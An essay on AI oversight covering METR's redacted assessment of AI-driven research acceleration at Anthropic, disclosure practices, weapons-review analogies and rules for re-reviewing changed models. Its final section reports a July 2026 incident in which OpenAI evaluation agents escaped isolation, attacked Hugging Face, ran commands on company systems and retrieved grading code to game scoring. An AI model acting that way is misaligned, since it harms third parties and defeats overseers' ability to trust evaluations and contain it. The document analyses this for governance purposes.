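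According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The answer helps determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of two years' normal progress in one year. The team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

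METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It also concluded that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

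The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Readers with only these figures could reasonably suspect a much smaller acceleration than METR reported.

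METR saw more than it could publish, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

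*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as having observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters because whether the acceleration will continue is probably more important to a government than whether it has reached 1.9 or 2.1, and it is the part outsiders are least able to check.

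METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than leaving gaps unexplained, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Reviewers can also lack access to information, in which case there is nothing to redact. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject, and it disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised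 redactions.

### The August risk report

METR's team also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this statement with the private text, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

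METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it understated how close the company was to its own threshold and how unsure the company was of being below it. A ministry would mislead people in the same way if it announced that a cluster bomb met a 1 per cent limit on unexploded bomblets when its best estimate was 0.98 per cent and the true rate could easily be higher.

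METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

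A report can also leave out evidence without visible redactions. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February 2026 risk report, but METR found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used the models. When METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer, a mistake that readers could not have found from the company's summary alone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but considered the report's own evidence inadequate.

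Outsiders have seen such material on varying terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its draft with and without redactions. METR (2026) also received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in the public version. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared.

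A veto over publication is worse than a right to redact because it can hide the fact that a review took place. Anthropic had such a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But under those terms a company could block a critical review without the public ever finding out, so an evaluator should insist on being able to announce that it has finished its work.

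### Parliament asks for the evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

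Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify refusing to show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also took the refusal as a sign that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on this point. Anthropic objects that the information would help its competitors, but giving the committee confidential access would mostly avoid that if it could keep the document secure. Each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. But members of a parliamentary committee answer to voters and, unlike METR, do not depend on Anthropic for future access. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get METR's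 report.

### Cryptographic weaknesses kept secret

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld evidence for a stronger reason. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they kept their methods secret.

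The companies disclosed enough of their conclusion for the public to act on it. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. An organisation that runs a website can do the same without knowing how the attack works.

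After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. This provides some outside confirmation, because the agency has its own experts and did not make the discovery.

Publishing the methods could help criminals attack systems that nobody has yet repaired, whereas most of what METR could not discuss would help rival companies. But secrecy also means that people responsible for hospitals or banks don't know which of their systems are affected, so they can't decide what to replace first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but warns against assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few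 companies. Another laboratory could find the same weaknesses next month, so the companies' silence protects people only if they use the time to change their systems.

### Ways to disclose more

When the evidence has to stay secret, the most direct remedy is to have outsiders with security clearances review it. A defense ministry could let an independent, cleared lawyer read a sample of its weapons reviews each year and report publicly on their quality. Without identifying any weapon, the lawyer could say how often reviewers had the test results they needed. AI companies already do more of this than most armies. METR and others read the companies' confidential material and publish their opinions.

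This works less well for AI than it would for weapons. A cleared lawyer would apply rules that other lawyers can read and dispute, but AI safety experts have not settled how to interpret much of the evidence. METR noted that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a similar argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* before the assessment appeared. She values outside evaluators but argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone else has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

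A company could reduce the problem by giving the same evidence to two teams that do not see each other's conclusions. If both estimated that progress had doubled, readers would have more reason to believe it. If they disagreed, that would also be useful to know. Evaluators are scarce, so this probably makes sense only for the most important decisions.

Publishing conditions of use would let outsiders watch for breaches. If Belgium published the safe firing distances for its non-lethal projectiles, a journalist who filmed soldiers firing at closer range could compare the footage with those limits. Some conditions are too revealing to publish, such as the weather in which a vehicle's sensors fail. AI companies could be more open about many of theirs. Publishing a rule that a model may run experiments only under live monitoring would reveal little to a criminal, but it would let an employee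 recognise and report a violation.

Counts of approvals and refusals take little effort to publish and reveal almost nothing secret, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a country reviews three weapons a year and a strict reviewer would refuse 5 per cent of them on average. The chance of no refusals in ten years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, so a decade without refusals would not prove that the reviewer was lax. The totals should therefore also include conditional approvals and withdrawn requests, because much of the Dutch commission's influence would appear there.

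An AI company makes even fewer major releases. A bare count would also record GPT-6.2 Astra as a simple approval, although SecureBio's tests led OpenAI to change the model. It would be more useful to publish how often reviewers asked for changes, how many launches the company delayed, and how often executives overruled an objection.

Delayed disclosure would eventually let outsiders examine the evidence. It would come too late to affect the decision, but a reviewer who expects others to read the file in five years has a reason to do the work properly. Information about AI training loses commercial value quickly when progress is fast, so many of Anthropic's redactions might be safe to lift within a year or two. SB 53 already requires companies to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to release it afterwards.

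No single waiting period would suit every redaction. Instructions for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish. The cryptographic methods could remain dangerous even after websites adopt new standards, because an attacker may have stored messages encrypted under the old ones to read later. Each redaction could instead have a review date, when someone outside the company who had read the hidden text could decide whether the original reason still applied.

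## Systems that change after approval

A reviewer approves a weapon as it exists at the time. Forces may later add sensors, install new software or use it in places that nobody considered during the review. Developers change AI models much more often, and customers keep finding new uses for them, so a release gate needs a rule for when an earlier decision no longer holds.

### What reopens a weapons review

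States reopen reviews for different reasons, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey. Switzerland reviews a weapon again if a modification alters its performance or intended use. Germany reviews significantly modified weapons, while Sweden's delegation monitors planned modifications of all types of weapons, with no stated threshold. Under the British defence ministry's 2016 account, any change in a system's use or capability requires further review.

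Belgium can reopen a case even if the weapon hasn't changed. Its rules call for another review when new information might affect the commission's advice, such as evidence that a non-lethal projectile has caused serious injuries at a distance the commission had considered safe. The head of the legal department may also order a new review.

Norway reviews existing weapons particularly when it takes on new legal obligations. For example, a country that joins the treaty on cluster munitions has to check the shells already in its depots. Buchan considers a new review mandatory whenever a state's international obligations change. To avoid surprises, Norway and New Zealand consider likely legal developments during the original review, but Belgium does not. Buchan suspects that states look ahead mainly to save money, because a weapon that the law may soon prohibit is a poor investment.

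The Dutch commission can revisit its advice on request or on its own initiative, and it extensively revised one opinion in 2015. It can also approve a weapon on condition of another review after a set period. This is useful because the later review does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. An engineer may not realise that a modification matters legally, and a unit in the field may never report an injury to the lawyers.

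The Dutch condition requires a new review, but the survey does not mention that an approval lapses if that review is late. For AI, an expiry date would probably work better. If Heron's approval ended after six months, the product team would have to ask for a new decision to keep selling the model. The company could keep postponing a scheduled review while sales continued if the approval had no expiry date.

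### Buchan's material change rule

Article 36 covers "new" weapons. Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new again, and so needs another review, only after a material change. He gives the example of software that defends a state's own computer networks, which needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks. Making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not require a new review, because the drone still does the same things.

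He leaves the assessment to reviewers case by case and concludes that AI weapons do not need continuous review throughout their lives. The wording of Article 36 supports him, since it is hard to keep describing an unchanged weapon as new. A practical argument for his view is that a permanent duty might further discourage the many states that do not seem to review weapons at all.

The rule is harder to apply to a weapon that learns in use. Buchan would deal with the risk of new behaviour mainly at the original review, by restricting or rejecting the weapon. But an approved weapon might gradually learn to treat a wider range of vehicles as targets. That change is surely material, yet no engineer decided to make it, so nobody has an obvious reason to request another legal review. The state would have to keep checking the weapon to discover that it needed one.

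Small changes can also add up. Suppose a ministry treats a 25 per cent rise in a weapon's error rate as material, and each of ten software updates raises the rate by 10 per cent. No single update reaches the limit, but the final error rate is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. The ministry can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that a lawyer reviewed. The third update would then trigger a review, because 1.1³ is about 1.33.

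### Australia's three stages

Buchan cites Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews and a 2023 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders as examples of the continuous approach he rejects. Damian Copeland is a colonel and senior lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, which wrote the guide. He describes the approach in the Lieber Institute's *AWS (Autonomous Weapon Systems) Legal Review Series* (2024).

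Copeland divides the review into three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers explain the state's legal obligations to designers and developers. In the determinative stage, they decide whether the weapon is lawful, before anyone uses it in armed conflict. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in service.

Australia's earlier rule was closer to Buchan's. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) required a legal review before a "new or materially modified" weapon entered service. Staff also had to involve lawyers at every formal decision gate, so early legal advice predates the 2024 guide. The guide's larger change was to continue reviewing autonomous weapons after they enter service.

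Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare two uses of a heavy machine gun. When a soldier fires it, the reviewer can assume that the soldier will distinguish civilians from combatants and spare anyone who is out of the fight. If the same gun defends a position by itself, the reviewer has to examine whether the software can follow those rules. Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, concludes that the traditional review is insufficient for autonomous weapons because it does not consider the rules on the use of force in detail.

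He therefore adds a "functional review" of the software. Reviewers identify each targeting task that the law regulates, set the standard the software must meet, and test it in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. They also decide how much human control the weapon needs and who is responsible for its use. Sanders and Copeland imagine a drone that can recognise a military target well enough from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer would restrict its use accordingly.

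A finding like this can go out of date more easily than a finding that a bullet does not expand. The drone may encounter smoke or vehicles unlike those in the tests, a learning system may change how it operates, and engineers may improve the software. Sanders and Copeland suggest that legal advisers in the field could assess small operational changes by building on the earlier review, without repeating it in full. They say larger changes, such as adding machine learning, may need analysis at a senior level of government.

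In March 2024 Copeland wrote that Australia would try out the functional review over the next 12 to 24 months. The governance stage may be hard to carry out for rarely used weapons. Suppose a weapon's rate of serious errors doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, and the army fires it 50 times in a year. The chance of seeing no errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so a year without errors would be weak evidence that the rate had not risen. Regular tests on a range would be more informative. A popular AI model produces far more evidence. In a million uses, the same doubling would raise the expected number of errors from 10,000 to 20,000, which a company could hardly miss if its monitoring recognised the errors.

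Buchan and Copeland would probably agree about most deliberate modifications. They disagree mainly about whether a state has to look for changes that nobody has reported. Copeland's argument is stronger for systems that learn or move into unfamiliar surroundings, because Buchan's material change rule can't work there unless somebody monitors the system. But the rule is still useful for deciding when monitoring has found enough to require a new decision. Without that threshold, many people could watch a system deteriorate without any of them being responsible for withdrawing its approval.

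Another option is to stop a weapon from changing itself. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which covers the talks, records some concern about the word "significantly". A few participants also wanted the draft to require new training and technical support after modifications, because AI systems are continuously updated.

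A weapon that doesn't learn in service is much easier to review, because its software changes only when somebody installs an update. Most frontier models already work this way, with weights that stay fixed after release until the developer replaces them with a new version. But the tools, stored information and instructions around the model can change every day, and a review of the weights alone would miss those changes.

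### When AI developers test again

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could handle repeated testing. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code of Practice, and does not present it as a recommendation. The developer runs short tests, possibly automated, after each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) and after each phase of further training. The developer also runs these tests before giving more teams access, adding tools, or using the model for significant internal operations. A new ability on a benchmark can also trigger the tests.

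The full risk assessment comes before release and again after any material change in the model's abilities, behaviour, configuration or surroundings, or any change in the assumptions behind the original decision. The short tests help the developer find out whether a change is material. This division between short tests and full assessments resembles Sanders and Copeland's idea of field reviews for small changes and senior reviews for large ones.

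Anthropic's 2024 policy set the interval between tests at a fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for a sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, a developer would reach six test points under METR's doubling rule, three under a fourfold rule and two under a sixfold rule. Both companies also set time limits, since further training can improve a model without using much more computing power.

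OpenAI's 2025 framework is closer to Buchan's approach. It covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. It also covers minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI decides whether a change meets these tests, so the rule depends on the company recognising that its reports are out of date.

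The EU rules are closer to Australia's approach. METR quotes European Commission guidelines that treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, not as a new model. The developer must assess systemic risk continuously throughout that lifecycle, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. This duty doesn't depend on whether an updated model counts as new, which avoids the problem Buchan finds in the wording of Article 36.

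According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code of Practice requires a company to repeat its full assessment after a substantial change in the model's use or integration, and whenever it is foreseeable that its reasons for accepting a risk will no longer hold. The company must also update its report to the EU's AI Office as risks develop. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed model on the market.

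Under METR's example, which follows the Code here, the developer also reassesses its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It may skip this if nothing relevant has changed since its last report, if a more capable model will be released within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. For a company that releases a stronger model every two or three months, the six-month limit would rarely matter. Its older models would drop out of regular reassessment as soon as they were no longer the most capable, even if millions of people still used them with increasingly powerful tools. A simple remedy would be to reassess every model still on sale.

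### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has another way to deal with frequent changes. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers may be able to improve several times a year by retraining it on more data. In December 2022 Congress expressly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

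The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. The ordinary rules apply to changes outside the plan.

For example, a program might detect signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its plan could let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the update, provided the updated program still finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a set of test scans. The manufacturer could not use the plan to turn the program into a detector of brain tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

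An AI release gate could use similar plans for routine changes, such as training a model to refuse a newly discovered type of dangerous request. The reviewer would approve the tests and pass marks in advance and name the person who must confirm the results. The company could then release a fix quickly but couldn't lower the pass mark after a disappointing test.

A plan is much less suitable for a major training run, because the developer cannot list all the abilities the model may gain. A general-purpose model also has no narrow intended use to limit the changes. The FDA also reviews plans as an outside approver, whereas a company that approved its own plan would be giving itself permission in advance.

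Reusing the same tests causes another problem. Suppose an unsafe update has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The plan should therefore require fresh test questions and a record of failed attempts.

### Four changes to Heron

Suppose a reviewer has approved Heron for public use on the company's own servers. Heron answers questions in text, has filters against misuse, cannot use tools, and has a fixed limit on computing power per answer. The company then makes four changes, one after another.

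| Change | Material change rule | Review throughout the model's life | Who can make the change | Whether the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small safety update | No new review if little else changes | Short tests, then monitoring | The company | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Tools and long-running tasks | New review | Full assessment, then monitoring of whole tasks | The company, and customers who connect their own tools | It can withdraw access, but not undo what Heron has already done |
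| Ten times the computing power per answer | New review if Heron's abilities rise materially | Tests at the new level, then monitoring | The company, and to some extent customers who make repeated attempts | Yes, for future answers |
| Publication of the weights | New review | Full assessment beforehand, with little monitoring possible afterwards | The company at first, then anyone with a copy | No |

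The safety update trains Heron to refuse requests for help with evading biological screening. It resembles Buchan's lighter drone if the rest of Heron's behaviour stays the same. The company needs a short test to confirm that, because further training can change other behaviour, such as how often Heron refuses legitimate questions from virologists. A full review would do more harm than good if it left the dangerous answers available for another month. An advance plan would suit this change.

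Next, the company lets Heron browse the web, run programs and work for hours without supervision. The weights haven't changed, but Heron can now act on its own answers. This change is close to Buchan's example of defensive software that gains the ability to enter an attacker's network, so both rules call for a new review.

Long tasks also make the old test results much less reassuring. If Heron makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 steps, a single answer is unlikely to contain one. In a task of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Reviewers would need to test whole tasks and measure how often Heron corrects its mistakes.

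Customers may make this change before the company does. They can write software that passes Heron's answers to other programs and sends back the results, which gives a text-only model something like tools. A developer that monitors use on its own servers might notice this, but a reviewer who waited for the company to announce a new feature would not. When deciding on approval, reviewers should therefore consider the tools that customers could easily add.

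Giving Heron ten times as much computing power per answer is the hardest change to classify. It doesn't involve retraining the model, so the training compute that SB 53's threshold depends on stays the same. The extra power may not improve a simple letter but may let Heron solve a difficult hacking problem. The Swiss rule would require a review if the change altered performance. The company can't know whether it does without testing, so in practice both rules require tests at the higher level of computing power. The EU Code allows for this by listing computing power during use among the possible triggers for short tests.

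Customers can get part of the same effect by making more attempts. If Heron solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. This helps a user who can recognise the right answer, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. The company can limit the number of requests from one account, but a determined user may open several accounts. The original reviewer should therefore test Heron with many attempts and with more computing power than the approval allows. The company could then raise that limit within the tested range without a new full review.

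Each new test should cover the combination of changes that people will be able to use, because changes that pass separately may be dangerous together. Heron might have passed its tests with tools at the original computing level, and without tools at ten times that level, but become much more dangerous with tools at the higher level.

Both rules require a review before the company publishes the weights. After that, the company can no longer see most of Heron's use, so the Australian governance stage has little information to draw on. Other people can also extend the earlier changes by connecting better tools or using a thousand times more computing power on a problem. The reviewer has to assess what Heron could do after such changes, including with tools that may not exist for another year or two.

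### After the Hugging Face break-in

A model can also turn out to be more dangerous than the reviewer thought even if it hasn't changed, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's brief independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

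Some agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

A strict material change rule might not reopen any approval after the attack, because the attack did not change the models. Belgium's rule would, because the incident provided new information about what the models could do and how well the company could contain them. Any AI release gate should have a similar rule. The UN expert group's December draft required states to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may break the law of war, but did not expressly link these investigations to a new review of the weapon. The EU Code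 links incidents to reviews more closely. A serious incident or near miss can require a company to re-examine its safety framework, and incident reports can lead to a full reassessment of a model.

An incident should reopen an approval if it contradicts something the reviewer relied on, regardless of how much damage it caused. If OpenAI had approved these tests on the assumption that the agents were isolated from one another, the message board would be enough to reopen the approval, even if no agent had attacked anyone. The same would apply to other tests that used the same form of isolation, whichever model was involved.

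If the stolen grading code let agents see or change how testers scored them, the affected results are no longer reliable evidence of the agents' abilities or behaviour. Any release decision that relied on those results would need another review. Decisions based on unaffected tests could stand, although the reviewer should check whether the same models had found similar ways into other evaluations.

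Common failures need a numerical limit, because a reviewer who approves a widely used model expects some of them. Suppose the approval assumed an average of ten serious failures a day. If failures occur independently, at least 12 would happen by chance on about 30 per cent of days, which would be a weak reason to reopen the decision. At least 20 would happen by chance only about one day in 290. The company could commit to investigating when failures reach 20 in a day, and to reopening the approval if the higher rate continued. For an event the reviewer had assumed would not happen, such as an agent escaping its test environment, one case should be enough.

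A company can reopen an approval without shutting down the model. While reviewers investigate, it could remove internet access, shorten tasks or limit use to a few supervised teams. But if the incident undermines the safeguards, the affected use should stop until someone has checked them. The company also needs to decide in advance who can order these measures, because calling a meeting during an attack may take too long.

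California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Whether or not the court agrees, a similar break-in would now be much easier to foresee, so a developer that left its approvals unchanged would have to explain why it thought the same assumptions were still safe.
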